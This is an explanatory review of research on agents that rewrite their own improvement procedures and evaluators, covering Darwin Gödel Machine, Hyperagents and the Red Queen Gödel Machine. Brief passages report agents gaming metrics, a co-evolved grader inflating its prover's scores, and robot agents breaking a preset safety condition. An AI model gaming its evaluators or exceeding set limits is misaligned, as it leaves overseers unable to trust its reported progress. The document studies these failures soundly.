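Agents can now choose and combine learning methods well enough to do useful work. In *Athanor* (Zhang, Ling and Wei, 2026), four agents took 104 hours to train a raw 4-billion-parameter model to match the version its developer had finetuned to follow instructions. They succeeded by combining known methods and each other's models. Liu and van der Schaar's assessment holds up better for agents that direct their own learning.

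| System | What the agent chooses | What others decide | Whose learning changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Training text, or settings from a menu | When to update, and the reward | Its own |
| SCoL | Which layers to update | Training settings and the reward | Its own |
| SelfMem | How to store and find information | The final test | Its own |
| DiscoRL | Nothing about how it learns | The training process learns the update rule | The agents' |
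| TasteVal | Which experiments to run | The problem, budget and scoring | Other models' |
| AI4AI-Bench | Almost any part of the training code | The time limit and final evaluator | Other models' |

The agents with the most freedom work on other models, while those that change themselves have only a few narrow options. Cost may be one reason, since trying hundreds of updates is affordable with a 7-billion-parameter model but not with a leading one. An agent that experiments on another model can also discard a failed attempt without damaging its own judgment.

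### Signs that an agent is choosing badly

An agent can start making the same choice every time. When Wang and colleagues first trained SCoL to imitate its best choices, as SEAL does, the model soon began proposing the same few sets of layers repeatedly, so they switched to a training method that preserved more variety. A designer can detect this problem by counting how many different choices an agent makes across lessons. If the count falls to one or two, a fixed rule would do the same job with less computation.

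Agents can also mistake luck for improvement. In the strongest human attempts at TasteVal, people first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The training process can compensate by running the starting method several times and giving the agent the spread of results before the agent chooses anything.

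Another sign is a run of experiments that repeat old ideas. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) reports that progress often slows when agents finetune models in a loop. It suggests that one cause is that the agent always sees the same view of the results, and its method lets the agent change what it observes when choosing the next experiment. For example, an agent that sees only an average score can't tell which skill has stopped improving.

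Finally, an agent may spend a lot of computing power on adjustments that a simpler program could make. Chi and colleagues cite a study in which agents were free to rewrite a training script but mostly tuned its settings, and did this worse than standard optimisation programs.

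## Letting the agent rewrite its improvement procedure

An agent can choose its own tasks and learning methods while the procedure that improves it stays as people wrote it. That procedure determines what to change based on the agent's results, then makes the change. Letting the agent edit the procedure can have larger consequences, because an edit can help or harm every later round of improvement.

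To test whether such edits help, researchers need to compare two systems that start with the same agent and resources, one that always uses the initial improvement procedure and one that can change it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) calls the first a fixed-improver control. The closest experiment to this design is in *Hyperagents*, which builds on an earlier system called the Darwin Gödel Machine.

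### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with a simple coding agent, which consists of a language model with frozen weights, a command line and a file editor. Each round then runs as follows:

1. A selection rule picks a parent from the archive, which holds every working agent so far. The rule favours agents that score well and have few children.
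2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one improvement and writes it up like a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent makes that improvement to a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks, then more if it does well.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

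After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes the agents made to themselves included a more precise file editor and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best.

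Low-scoring agents stay in the archive because a later change may build on them. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. The best score was 23.0% when the researchers kept only the newest working agent, and 39.7% when they always chose the top scorer as the parent.

In another version, the starting agent made every edit. Its children could get better at coding tasks but made no edits themselves. This version reached 39.0%, so agents that had improved at coding were probably better at improving agents too. Both versions ran for the same number of rounds, but a full run cost about $22,000 and a run of this version about $10,000.

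The agents could not change step 2, in which o1 worked from a prompt written by people. The prompt asks for one plan to improve the agent's coding ability, and it supplies the software problem, the agent's attempted fix and the test results. This works for coding because writing better code and rewriting one's own code take much the same skill. In other domains, the skills can differ. *Hyperagents* gives the example of an agent that gets better at writing poetry, which doesn't make it better at reprogramming itself.

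### What Hyperagents made editable

*Hyperagents*, which Zhang and colleagues released in March 2026 and revised that November, drops the handwritten diagnosis. Each agent is a single program containing a task agent and a meta agent. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the results of earlier agents and the number of rounds left. Its initial one-line instruction is to modify any part of the code. It has to work out what needs changing, which can include its own code.

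The agent can rewrite its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the way it organises calls to the language model. It cannot change the evaluator, the task data, the underlying model or the number of rounds (100 in the main experiment). It can change how parents are selected only in one separate experiment. Neither the task agent nor the meta agent can see the test tasks.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* makes the related point that an editable meta agent doesn't imply editable rules for evaluating or accepting changes. So the experiment moves one function to the agent but doesn't change what judges progress.

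For the control, the researchers froze the meta agent, so the initial version made every change in the run and any improvements to it in later programs went unused. They also ran the original Darwin Gödel Machine, whose prompt was about coding, and a version with a prompt they had customised by hand for the new tasks.

### Comparing the editable and fixed versions

The agents practised two tasks in the same run. In paper review, the agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the formula a learning algorithm uses to measure how well a simulated four-legged robot is doing. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward and were tested on writing one for getting the robot's torso as high as possible.

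Zhang and colleagues ran each version five times. The table gives the median test score, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| **Editable meta agent** | **0.710** (0.590–0.750) | **0.372** (0.355–0.436) |
| Hand-customised prompt | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Frozen meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
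| Editable meta agent, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |

The editable version did significantly better on both tasks than the frozen version, the version without an archive and the original Darwin Gödel Machine. Its lead over the hand-customised version was not significant on either task.

With only five runs, these intervals are the range from the worst run to the best. The worst editable run therefore beat the best frozen run on both tasks, though only narrowly on robot design. Smaller differences are hard to detect with five runs, because the Wilcoxon signed-rank test the researchers used can reach the usual significance threshold only if the same version wins all five pairs. The editable version may be better than the hand-customised one, but this experiment can't show whether it is.

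In paper review, the starting agent scored 0.0 because it didn't put its answers in the required format, so the evaluator counted them all as wrong. The underlying model could have judged papers to some extent from the beginning. Since there are only two possible answers, an agent that fixed the format and then guessed at random would score about 0.5. Much of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 could therefore come from this small fix, with perhaps 0.2 coming from better judgment. The frozen version's median of 0.0 suggests that in most runs it never fixed the format.

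So the frozen meta agent, with its one-line instruction, was a very weak procedure. The experiment shows that an agent can improve on such a procedure, but it is less clear that an agent can improve on a good one. The most direct evidence on that is the hand-customised version, which used a fairly simple prompt, about a page long and mostly the same as the original. The main changes are that the prompt shows the diagnosing model the task agent's code as well as the coding agent's, and replaces the material about software problems with a description of the task and a report on the results. With those changes, the median rose from 0.0 to 0.590 on paper review and from 0.0 to 0.348 on robot design.

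The editable meta agent therefore did at least as well as a good handcrafted rule. It also saved people from rewriting the prompt for each new domain. That was perhaps an afternoon's work here, but the saving would be larger in a domain where nobody knows what a good prompt should contain.

Agents from the editable version almost always wrote rewards that led to jumping, while those from the hand-customised version often got stuck at standing, a difference in behaviour that the scores only partly capture. A reward for torso height alone teaches the robot to stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. Jumping scores higher, but the robot has to crouch first, and crouching lowers a reward based on height.

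Making the meta agent editable brought no clear advantage in coding, where the original prompt fits the task. On the full Polyglot test, the editable version's score rose from 0.084 to 0.267, while the original Darwin Gödel Machine's rose from 0.142 to 0.307.

### Does the skill of improving carry over?

A meta agent might have learned only how to fix paper reviewers and robot rewards. To find out whether it had learned something more general, Zhang and colleagues defined a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k:

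imp@k = (score of the best task agent produced within k rounds) − (score of the starting task agent).

The meta agent under test makes every change and stays the same throughout, so the measure reflects how well it improves other agents rather than itself. The researchers choose the best task agent on a validation set and score it on separate test tasks. If the starting agent scores 0.10 and the best of the next 50 scores 0.45, imp@50 is 0.35. A known weakness is that a rise from 0.0 to 0.1 counts as much as a rise from 0.7 to 0.8, although the second is usually harder.

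The new task was grading solutions to problems from mathematics olympiads. An agent gives each solution one of four grades, and its score is the share of its grades that match an expert's. From each of the five earlier runs, the researchers took one agent whose descendants had improved quickly, not necessarily the highest-scoring one. They then separated each agent's two halves by sorting its code changes by file, so that they could transfer either half alone.

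| What they transferred | imp@50 in each run | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.630 |

The meta agent accounts for nearly all of the benefit. This is the best evidence in the paper that the agents had learned something about how to improve agents, because knowing about paper review or robots would help little with grading proofs. Agents from the hand-customised version had an imp@50 of 0.0 when the researchers transferred them in the same way. Their earlier success had depended on a prompt that people wrote for the old tasks.

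The starting grader also scored 0.0 because of its output format. But random guessing among four grades would earn only about 0.25, so most of the gain to 0.62 must come from better grading. ProofAutoGrader, a grader that other researchers designed by hand, scored 0.670 on the same test.

In a longer test, the meta agent could keep changing itself for 200 rounds. Runs that began with a transferred agent reached 0.640 (0.550–0.720) and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680), which isn't a significant difference. The agents that started from scratch nearly caught up, whereas one would expect the early lead to grow if each improvement sped up the next. Zhang and colleagues say they haven't shown self-accelerating improvement, and call it a long-term motivation for the work.

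A transferred meta agent also improved a strong human-designed grader, ProofAutoGrader, raising accuracy on the full set of problems from 0.561 to 0.601. The improved grader more often recognised solutions that were partly or almost right, which ProofAutoGrader tended to mark as simply correct or incorrect.

### When agents chose the parents too

In another experiment, the agents could also rewrite the rule that picks parents from the archive. The results support leaving that rule to people.

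The handcrafted rule works in three steps. It compares each agent's score α with a midpoint, which is the average of the three best scores in the archive:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − midpoint))).

It then divides s by one more than the number of working children *n* that the agent already has:

weight = s / (1 + n).

Finally, it picks each agent with a probability proportional to its weight. The midpoint rises as the archive improves, so an agent that was outstanding in round 10 may count as mediocre in round 80. (The Darwin Gödel Machine used a similar rule with the midpoint fixed at 0.5.)

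Suppose the midpoint is 0.60, and compare a strong parent that has already produced four children with a weaker one that has produced none.

| | Parent A | Parent B |
|---|---|---|
| Score, α | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Working children, n | 4 | 0 |
| s | 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731 | 1 / (1 + e¹) = 0.269 |
| Weight | 0.731 / 5 = 0.146 | 0.269 / 1 = 0.269 |

Parent B is about 1.8 times as likely to be picked as parent A, despite its lower score. If neither had any children, A would be about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as B, but A loses that lead once it has two children. The rule therefore favors high-scoring agents at first and less explored ones later.

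In the experiment, the agents began with a rule that selected parents at random, and they could replace it with any other rule. Each round used the newest agent's version to select the next parents. The table shows the average test score across paper review and robot design, again over five runs.

| Who chose the parents | Median score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice throughout | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
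| A rule that agents could rewrite | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| The handcrafted rule | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

None of the differences is significant, and the worst run with the handcrafted rule did worse than the worst run with random choice. Still, the order of the medians suggests that the agents learned something useful about selection but did not match the handcrafted rule.

In every run, the agents took only a few rounds to come up with a version of a classic method called upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus to each option's score and shrinks the bonus as that option gets more tries. Later agents added further bonuses for variety and recency, and some increased exploration by 40% when scores in the archive became too similar. Zhang and colleagues think the rules became too complicated and sensitive to work reliably.

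The comparison also somewhat favored the handcrafted rule, which worked well from the first round, while the agents had to spend part of the run replacing random choice. The agents also got poor feedback on their changes to the selection rule. An agent that edits a prompt soon sees whether its child scores better, but an agent that edits the selection rule sees only how the rest of the run turns out, not how it would have turned out under the old rule. This is a reason to keep parent selection fixed at first and to test any new rule in complete, separate runs.

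### What the agents built for themselves

Nobody told the meta agents to build tools for managing their own improvement, but they did. The paper describes several:

- **Performance tracking.** One agent wrote a program that records the score of each generation and compares the average of the last five with the average of the five before.
- **Memory.** Agents kept notes with diagnoses and plans. One recorded that generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh and that generation 64 was better balanced, and proposed combining the two.
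- **Bias checks.** An agent added code to detect when one answer dominated. In one case, the reviewer was accepting 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time. After the correction, its accuracy was 63%.
- **Planning by budget.** One meta agent gave itself different advice depending on the number of rounds left: make fundamental changes early on, and stick to safe fixes near the end.

The notes also record mistakes. After generation 65 made the reviewer less harsh, generation 66 accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%. The agent blamed overcorrection and added explicit grounds for rejection to the next prompt. Another agent had tried telling the reviewer to be rigorous and critical, found that unreliable, and concluded that a fixed series of steps works better than instructions about attitude. Later reviewers went through a checklist of weaknesses before deciding.

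These tools could plausibly explain the transfer results, since a performance tracker is as useful for grading proofs as for reviewing papers. But this explanation comes from reading the code, and the researchers didn't remove the tracker or the memory to see whether progress slowed. Notes can also look more useful than they are. In the systems Zhao and colleagues tested, scrambling an agent's condensed lessons often made little difference to its performance.

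"Unprompted" also needs qualification. The researchers gave the meta agent the earlier results and the number of rounds left, so it had the information it needed for tracking and budgeting. The model that made the changes, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had presumably seen many logging tools in its training data. The agents did decide on their own that such tools were worth building, a decision the handwritten prompt had kept them from making.

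### Evidence from other systems

In *MetaSkill-Evolve*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using written instructions instead of code. Their system has five agents that diagnose failures, look up related attempts, decide how many variants to try, propose edits and carry them out. All five run on the same frozen model, and each follows its own instruction file. A fast loop uses the agents to rewrite the task instructions. Every several rounds, a slower loop uses them to rewrite their own files. The slower loop runs less often so that each revision draws on the results of several edits, because revising the procedure after every round would make it react to single examples.

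The full system scored 6.4 and 8.1 percentage points higher on two question-answering tests than a version whose five files stayed fixed. The gain was 1.9 points on a household game where the model was already close to the maximum. The fixed version had already improved on a handwritten skill in the question-answering tests, so this comparison is better evidence than the one with the frozen meta agent that rewriting can help a decent starting procedure.

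The system also scores parents differently. A parent scores higher if it is accurate, if its recent children improved on it, and if it has had few turns. A mediocre agent whose procedure keeps producing better children can therefore outscore a good one that has stopped producing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine has no term for how much children improve on their parent, so it doesn't directly reward a good improver.

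*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* gives more reason for caution. Its meta-proposer rewrites the proposer's instructions for learning from the robot's failures. In the first attempt, none of the three rewrites was good enough to keep. The meta-proposer had filled them with operating tips for that robot, such as how high to hover, which belonged in the robot's instructions. The researchers then added a check that rejects any rewrite that mentions the robot's tools, body parts or movements. In the second attempt, the system kept one rewrite, which scored 112 out of 144, compared with 83 for the original.

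Part of that gain was luck. The original method, worded almost identically, had scored 117 in the first attempt, and it scored 83 in the second mostly because of one bad run. The researchers therefore ran each method three more times and tested the resulting agents on new kinds of task. All three runs of the rewritten method improved the robot agent, compared with one of three for the original. The rewritten method's agents passed 63 more episodes out of 297 than the original's on one test set and 76 more on another. But with three runs per method, a test that compares whole runs gives p-values of 0.15 and 0.10, so the advantage could be due to chance. The rewritten method's agents also broke a safety condition that the researchers had set in advance, because they touched the table in two test episodes and the original's agents never did.

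The robot study shows why this function takes so much work to evaluate. Scoring an edit to a task agent requires running the agent, but scoring an edit to the improvement procedure requires running the whole procedure. Because results vary widely from run to run, even hundreds of test episodes don't help much if they come from only three runs.

### Limits of the experiments

Progress in *Hyperagents* levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible, since an agent can learn only so much from 100 practice papers. A better meta agent can't solve this without control over the tasks. Letting it write new ones would bring back the problems of self-made curricula and make its scores harder to compare over time.

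A more serious problem is that the comparisons didn't fix the amount of computing power. The researchers gave every version the same number of rounds, but an agent could rewrite itself to make more calls to the model in each round, up to a time limit. The editable version may therefore have won partly by using more computation. *Dalek* (2026) cites a study which found that automatic changes to a scaffold don't consistently beat giving the original agent more computation, when both have the same budget and feedback. The gains in that study also carried over to new tasks only to a limited extent. A fair repeat of *Hyperagents* would give each version the same number of tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. A 100-round run used roughly 84 million tokens, 33 million to make changes and the rest to test the results.

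The results also depend on the underlying model. *Dalek* describes STOP, a 2024 system in which a program that improves other programs is applied to itself. Performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which made the changes in most of the *Hyperagents* experiments, is much stronger than GPT-4 but no longer among the best models. A current model might fix the output format on its first attempt even with a frozen meta agent, which would shrink the gap between the frozen and editable versions. But it might also make better use of an editable meta agent, so the experiment is worth repeating with each new generation of models.

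Two of the tasks are also narrow. In paper review, the score is agreement with past decisions, which are public, so the model may remember some of them from training. Robot design involves one robot and two goals.

### Signs that the procedure is getting worse

Self-edits often break the agent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench, only 51% of the new agents could still edit code, and the figure was 33% when the starting agent made all the edits. An archive limits the harm from these failures because the next round can start from any earlier agent. A designer can also log the share of new agents that still work, since a steady fall is an early warning that the procedure is damaging itself.

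Drift into task advice is harder to notice, because it can raise scores on the practice tasks. The robot study's check for forbidden words catches the obvious cases, but a capable model could give the same advice in general terms. A better test is to apply the current procedure to a kind of task it has never practised on, as the transfer experiment did. If the procedure improves a paper reviewer but can't improve a grader, its gains come from advice specific to papers.

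The designer should also save the initial procedure and periodically compare it with the current one. Each runs several times on unfamiliar tasks, starting from the same agent and using the same number of tokens. If the new procedure doesn't produce better agents, its edits have only added complexity, and the designer can restore the old one. The initial procedure should be the best that people could write, since almost any change will look like an improvement on a one-line instruction.

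## Judging whether the agent has improved

Every experiment on self-editing agents depends on a score, and in *Hyperagents* the agents could not change the program that calculated it. Judging progress is the most disputed of the seven functions because both obvious ways of assigning it can fail. A fixed evaluator may become useless as the agent improves, or the agent may learn to exploit it. An agent that grades its own work may gradually lower its standards without anyone noticing. Either failure also affects the choice of tasks, learning methods and self-edits, because the same scores guide them.

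### How fixed evaluators fail

A fixed evaluator stops being useful when it can no longer distinguish better agents from worse ones. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ran a search in which AI agents wrote scientific papers and one unchanging AI reviewer accepted or rejected them. By the end, the reviewer was accepting all 75 papers in the validation set, so its scores could no longer guide the search.

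Grading criteria can also become outdated as the agent's mistakes change. In *SkillRubric* (2026), which trains agents that work with both images and text, updating the criteria and the agent's guidance together during training worked better than updating either alone. The system in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) uses records of the agent's latest attempts to revise its criteria every round, and prioritizes the weaknesses that remain.

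Gaming is harder to detect than staleness because scores keep rising. Self-modifying agents have raised their scores without fixing the fault the scores were meant to measure.

### The generation-verification gap

An agent can take over the judging only if it can tell its good work from its bad. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, introduced a measure of this ability called the generation-verification gap. A generator *f* writes answers, and a verifier *g*, which may be the same model, approves or rejects each one. If J is accuracy measured against the true answers, then

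gap(f, g) = J(answers from f that g approves) − J(all answers from f).

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 60 times. It then checks its answers and approves 50 of them, of which 40 are right. Accuracy is 60% for all the answers and 80% for the approved ones, so the gap is 0.20. The relative gap divides this by the largest possible gain, here 0.40, which gives 0.50. A large gap is a good sign because training on the approved answers should improve the model.

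Song and colleagues measured the gap in models with up to 72 billion parameters, mainly on mathematics problems. When models reasoned through their own answers before scoring them, the relative gap grew with the computing power used to train the model. The smallest models had no positive gap, so they could not improve this way. On factual questions the gap was close to zero at every size, probably because checking a fact requires the same knowledge as stating it. On small Sudoku puzzles only the largest models had a substantial gap, and filtering raised one of these models' accuracy from 9% to 26%.

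They also varied the generator and verifier separately. With a fixed verifier, the gap shrank as the generator became stronger, because a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to spot.

In another experiment, models trained repeatedly on the answers they had approved. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed in models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered correctly more often on a single try, but they were less likely to find the correct answer at least once in many tries. Song and colleagues suggest that the models were converging on one answer per question, including wrong answers that they kept approving.

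To test this explanation, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model with two other verifiers. The variety of the model's answers no longer fell when they were checked against the correct answers. It fell as before when a 72-billion-parameter model did the checking, since that model also approved some wrong answers.

### Does the gap support intrinsic evaluation?

Liu and van der Schaar cite this work as evidence that static self-improvement loops lose effectiveness when agents become better at solving tasks than at evaluating their own solutions. The results partly support this claim, since the loops stalled and a fixed verifier became less useful as the generator improved. But the larger models were no worse at judging themselves, and were better when measured by the relative gap.

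The results also don't show that the agent should do the judging. In the loops that stalled, the model already judged its own answers, and the remedy that preserved variety was to supply true answers from outside. Liu and van der Schaar could reply that the researchers had fixed the checking method, and that an agent able to revise it might have improved for longer. Song and colleagues did not test this, but they found that requiring an answer to pass several kinds of check usually produced a larger gap than requiring one. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, the gap was 3.7 points with three checks and 2.5 with the best single check.

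These models date from 2023 and 2024, and versions trained to follow instructions did not always show the same trend with size. More recent systems do let the method of judging change.

### Agents that revise how they judge

Training a model on its own verdicts still has two problems. In R-Zero, the majority answers that the solver trained on became less accurate as training went on. Rewarding a solver for agreeing with its own majority can also make it collapse into always giving the same answer, right or wrong, because doing so earns the reward every time.

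Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, showed that a small number of reference items can keep a metric from collapsing. Their system builds a metric from small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of flaw, and searches for combinations that agree with ten reference items. A separate reference set is kept out of the search and used as an audit. On programming, database query and report-writing tasks, agents that used this metric to improve their skills gained 88% to 110% as much as agents that used the true answers or the best available rubric. When the researchers removed the safeguards that tied the metric to the references, it collapsed into a detector that measured nothing useful.

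Even with those safeguards, the agents developed skills that gamed the metric for reports. An independent judge caught the problem, and the researchers fixed it by adding one detector. Another judge then preferred the new reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference. Access to references therefore did not remove the need for a judge outside the loop.

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses no reference answers. An agent attempts a task, and an evaluator inspects the result. If the task is to prepare a budget, for example, the evaluator can open the spreadsheet and recalculate the totals. The evaluator's findings can change both the agent's instructions and the evaluator's own. The system adopts a new evaluator only if a fixed reviewer prefers its findings to the old evaluator's, regardless of which set the reviewer reads first.

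They tested it on 600 office tasks from AutomationBench, a test of work across business applications.

| Version | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by the initial evaluator | 31.2% |
| Agent improves, evaluator stays the same | 35.4% |
| Agent and evaluator both improve | 37.0% |
| Agent improves using the benchmark's own scores | 42.6% |

Most of the improvement came without any change to the evaluator. Letting the evaluator change added 1.6 points, less than the usual variation between runs. Lin and colleagues found clearer evidence that the evaluators improved when they gave the initial and final versions the same six attempts per task. The final evaluators picked a passing attempt 4.6 percentage points more often.

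The experiment provides little evidence about long-term drift, because the system had only three rounds per task and started afresh on each new task. Lin and colleagues also warn that the agent, evaluator and reviewer may share misunderstandings. In one case, the evaluator mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose a failing output.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, first published in June 2026 and revised since, lets evaluators improve during a long search but ties each one to correct answers. Its name comes from the hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Like *Hyperagents*, it keeps an archive of programs that can edit themselves, but each program contains evaluators as well as task agents and a meta agent.

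The system scores the evaluators against an anchor, a fixed set of ground-truth answers that the agents can't change. For a paper reviewer, the anchor is a set of papers with known decisions to accept or reject them. The search then runs as follows:

1. The system freezes one evaluator, which grades the work of every task agent for a period called an epoch.
2. During the epoch, the meta agents edit both task agents and evaluators, and the system scores the new evaluators on the anchor.
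3. At the end of the epoch, the best new evaluator replaces the frozen one if it has a higher anchor score. In a tie, the old evaluator stays.
4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the agents, their work and any scores from other sources, such as software tests.
5. The new evaluator grades an old agent's work only if the search returns to that agent.

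Freezing the evaluator holds all agents in an epoch to the same standard. Without erasure, an agent that scored well under a lenient evaluator would keep its advantage under a strict one. When Iacob and colleagues switched erasure off, the ranking of agents barely changed after the evaluator was replaced, and eventually the replacements stopped.

Redoing erased scores takes computing power, so each epoch is about twice as long as the one before. With this spacing, the system redoes, on average, at most two scores for each evaluation in the budget.

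### Comparing evaluators with different amounts of evidence

A new evaluator may have judged only a few anchor items, and a perfect record on five could be luck. The system therefore uses a cautious estimate of accuracy:

score = 5% quantile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F),

where S and F are the numbers of items that the evaluator judged correctly and incorrectly. The Beta distribution shows how plausible each possible accuracy is, given those results. Its 5% quantile is the level that the true accuracy has a 95% chance of exceeding, if every accuracy was equally likely beforehand.

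| Evaluator | Correct | Simple accuracy | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current evaluator | 19 of 20 | 95% | 0.79 |
| Challenger, early | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.61 |
| Challenger, later | 20 of 20 | 100% | 0.87 |

The challenger doesn't replace the current evaluator after five correct judgments, but does so if it gets all 20 right.

Iacob and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a replacement can lower accuracy on the anchor. Let Q be an evaluator's accuracy on the whole anchor, and suppose every evaluator's score is within η of its Q. Then

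Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

A replacement lowers accuracy most when the old evaluator's score is too low and the challenger's is too high, each by the full η. Suppose η is 0.03 and the old evaluator's accuracy is 0.80. Its score could be as low as 0.77, so a challenger with an accuracy of 0.75 could score 0.78 and replace it, lowering accuracy by 0.05. The drop can never exceed 0.06, which is twice η. If the system compares plain accuracy on the whole anchor, η is zero and every replacement is an improvement.

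In practice the guarantee can be weak, because η has to cover both chance error and the amount by which the score is deliberately set low. If the current evaluator in the table is really 95% accurate, its score is 0.16 too low, so η is at least 0.16 and the bound allows a fall of 0.32. The bound also doesn't cover work that is unlike the anchor, and an improving agent tends to produce such work.

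### Results against a fixed evaluator

The baseline was a similar search with a fixed evaluator. It combined the self-editing of *Hyperagents* with a more efficient way of choosing parent agents, based on how well their descendants perform.

| Domain | Measure | Red Queen Gödel Machine | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long programming tasks | Held-out tasks passed | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Polyglot, programming exercises | Held-out tasks passed | 71.7% | 69.9% |
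| Paper writing | Papers accepted by AI reviewers | 40.5% | 21.8% |
| Proof writing | Average grade out of 7 | 4.33 | 3.73 |
| Robot reward design | Jumping score | 0.365 | 0.306 |

The DeepSWE result comes from 28 held-out tasks, and the difference is 23 passes against 21. Each version had only one search, and a second search could easily reverse the order. Both agents ran GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. In a standard scaffold, the model passed 68.8% of the tasks at low effort and 83.0% at high effort.

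It is also unclear how much the evolving evaluator contributed on DeepSWE. The evaluator was a code reviewer that judged each patch (proposed code change) alongside the benchmark's tests. Iacob and colleagues compared its verdicts with the test results and found that every reviewer before the last had accepted at least 80% of the failing patches. The last accepted 21% of failing patches but only 35% of working ones. The search had already produced its best coding agent while the lenient reviewers were in place, so their verdicts can't have guided it much. The reviewer may have helped in another way, because 83% of the accepted code edits changed both the coder and the reviewer or code they shared. The search could also have been lucky.

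The paper-writing result is stronger. Four AI reviewers judged 100 papers from each writer, and all four accepted more from the new writer, including three reviewers that had not evolved with it. With a similar amount of search to the baseline, the new writer's acceptance rate was still 38.8%. But one reviewer accepted 1% of the baseline's papers, while another accepted 64% of the same papers. No human experts read the papers, so the result shows that the new writer is better at satisfying AI reviewers, but its papers may not be better science.

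In proof writing, the two approaches tied at 3.73 when they had used similar amounts of computing power, and the new method moved ahead only later in its run. Its prover also beat a system that people had designed for olympiad problems, which scored 4.07, but that lead depends on the grader that evolved with the prover. That grader gave full marks to 12 of the prover's 20 proofs, while two other graders gave full marks to 8 and 9. For each of the other provers, all three graders gave the same number of full marks. With the scores from the prover's own grader excluded, the new prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

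The grader may still be right, since its grades were the closest to human grades on a separate set of proofs. But parts that evolve together often come to depend on each other. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) reports a similar problem in four methods that improve an agent along with its library of written skills. Rewording the skills could remove most of the agent's gain over one without skills. A designer should therefore test an agent with evaluators that were not part of its own search.

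### Changing the tasks instead of the evaluator

The robot experiment changed the practice tasks using the same system of epochs. The agents had the same job as in *Hyperagents*, with practice on walking and a final test on jumping. After the first stage, the search added walking tasks with an obstacle in the robot's path, then tasks with a wider obstacle. The baseline used ordinary walking tasks throughout.

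All five searches with the changing tasks led to rewards that made the robot jump, compared with three of the five baseline searches. The average score was 19% higher, and results varied less. People wrote the schedule of obstacles in advance, so the experiment supports updating a test as an agent improves, but not letting the agent control the updates.

### Correcting a bias towards machine-written papers

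AI reviewers can favour AI-written text. The baseline's best reviewer accepted between 64% and 86% of the papers from the AI writers, but 45% of a set of human-written papers, half of which had actually been accepted. An anchor of human-written papers can't reveal this bias because it contains no AI-written ones.

Iacob and colleagues addressed it with an adversarial pool. Whenever a new reviewer replaces an old one, the machine-written papers that the old reviewer accepted go into the pool. Later reviewers gain credit for rejecting them:

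score = ½ (accuracy on good human papers) + ¼ (accuracy on bad human papers) + ¼ (share of the pool rejected).

The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and about 30% of machine-written ones. It treated the two groups more equally than the baseline's reviewer did, but its accuracy on the human papers was lower, at 80% compared with 88%.

Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody checked whether they were. Every machine-written paper in the pool counts as a mistake by the old reviewer. If some of those papers deserved acceptance, the new reviewer learned to reject good work. People could label a sample of the pool to estimate how many did.

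### Is the anchor necessary?

Iacob and colleagues switched off evaluator replacement, the adversarial pool and erasure in separate runs, but never the anchor. With replacement off, the best reviewer in the archive judged 78% of anchor papers correctly, compared with 91% when replacement was on and the pool was off. This supports replacing evaluators, but it doesn't show what would happen if evaluators could replace each other without the anchor's true answers.

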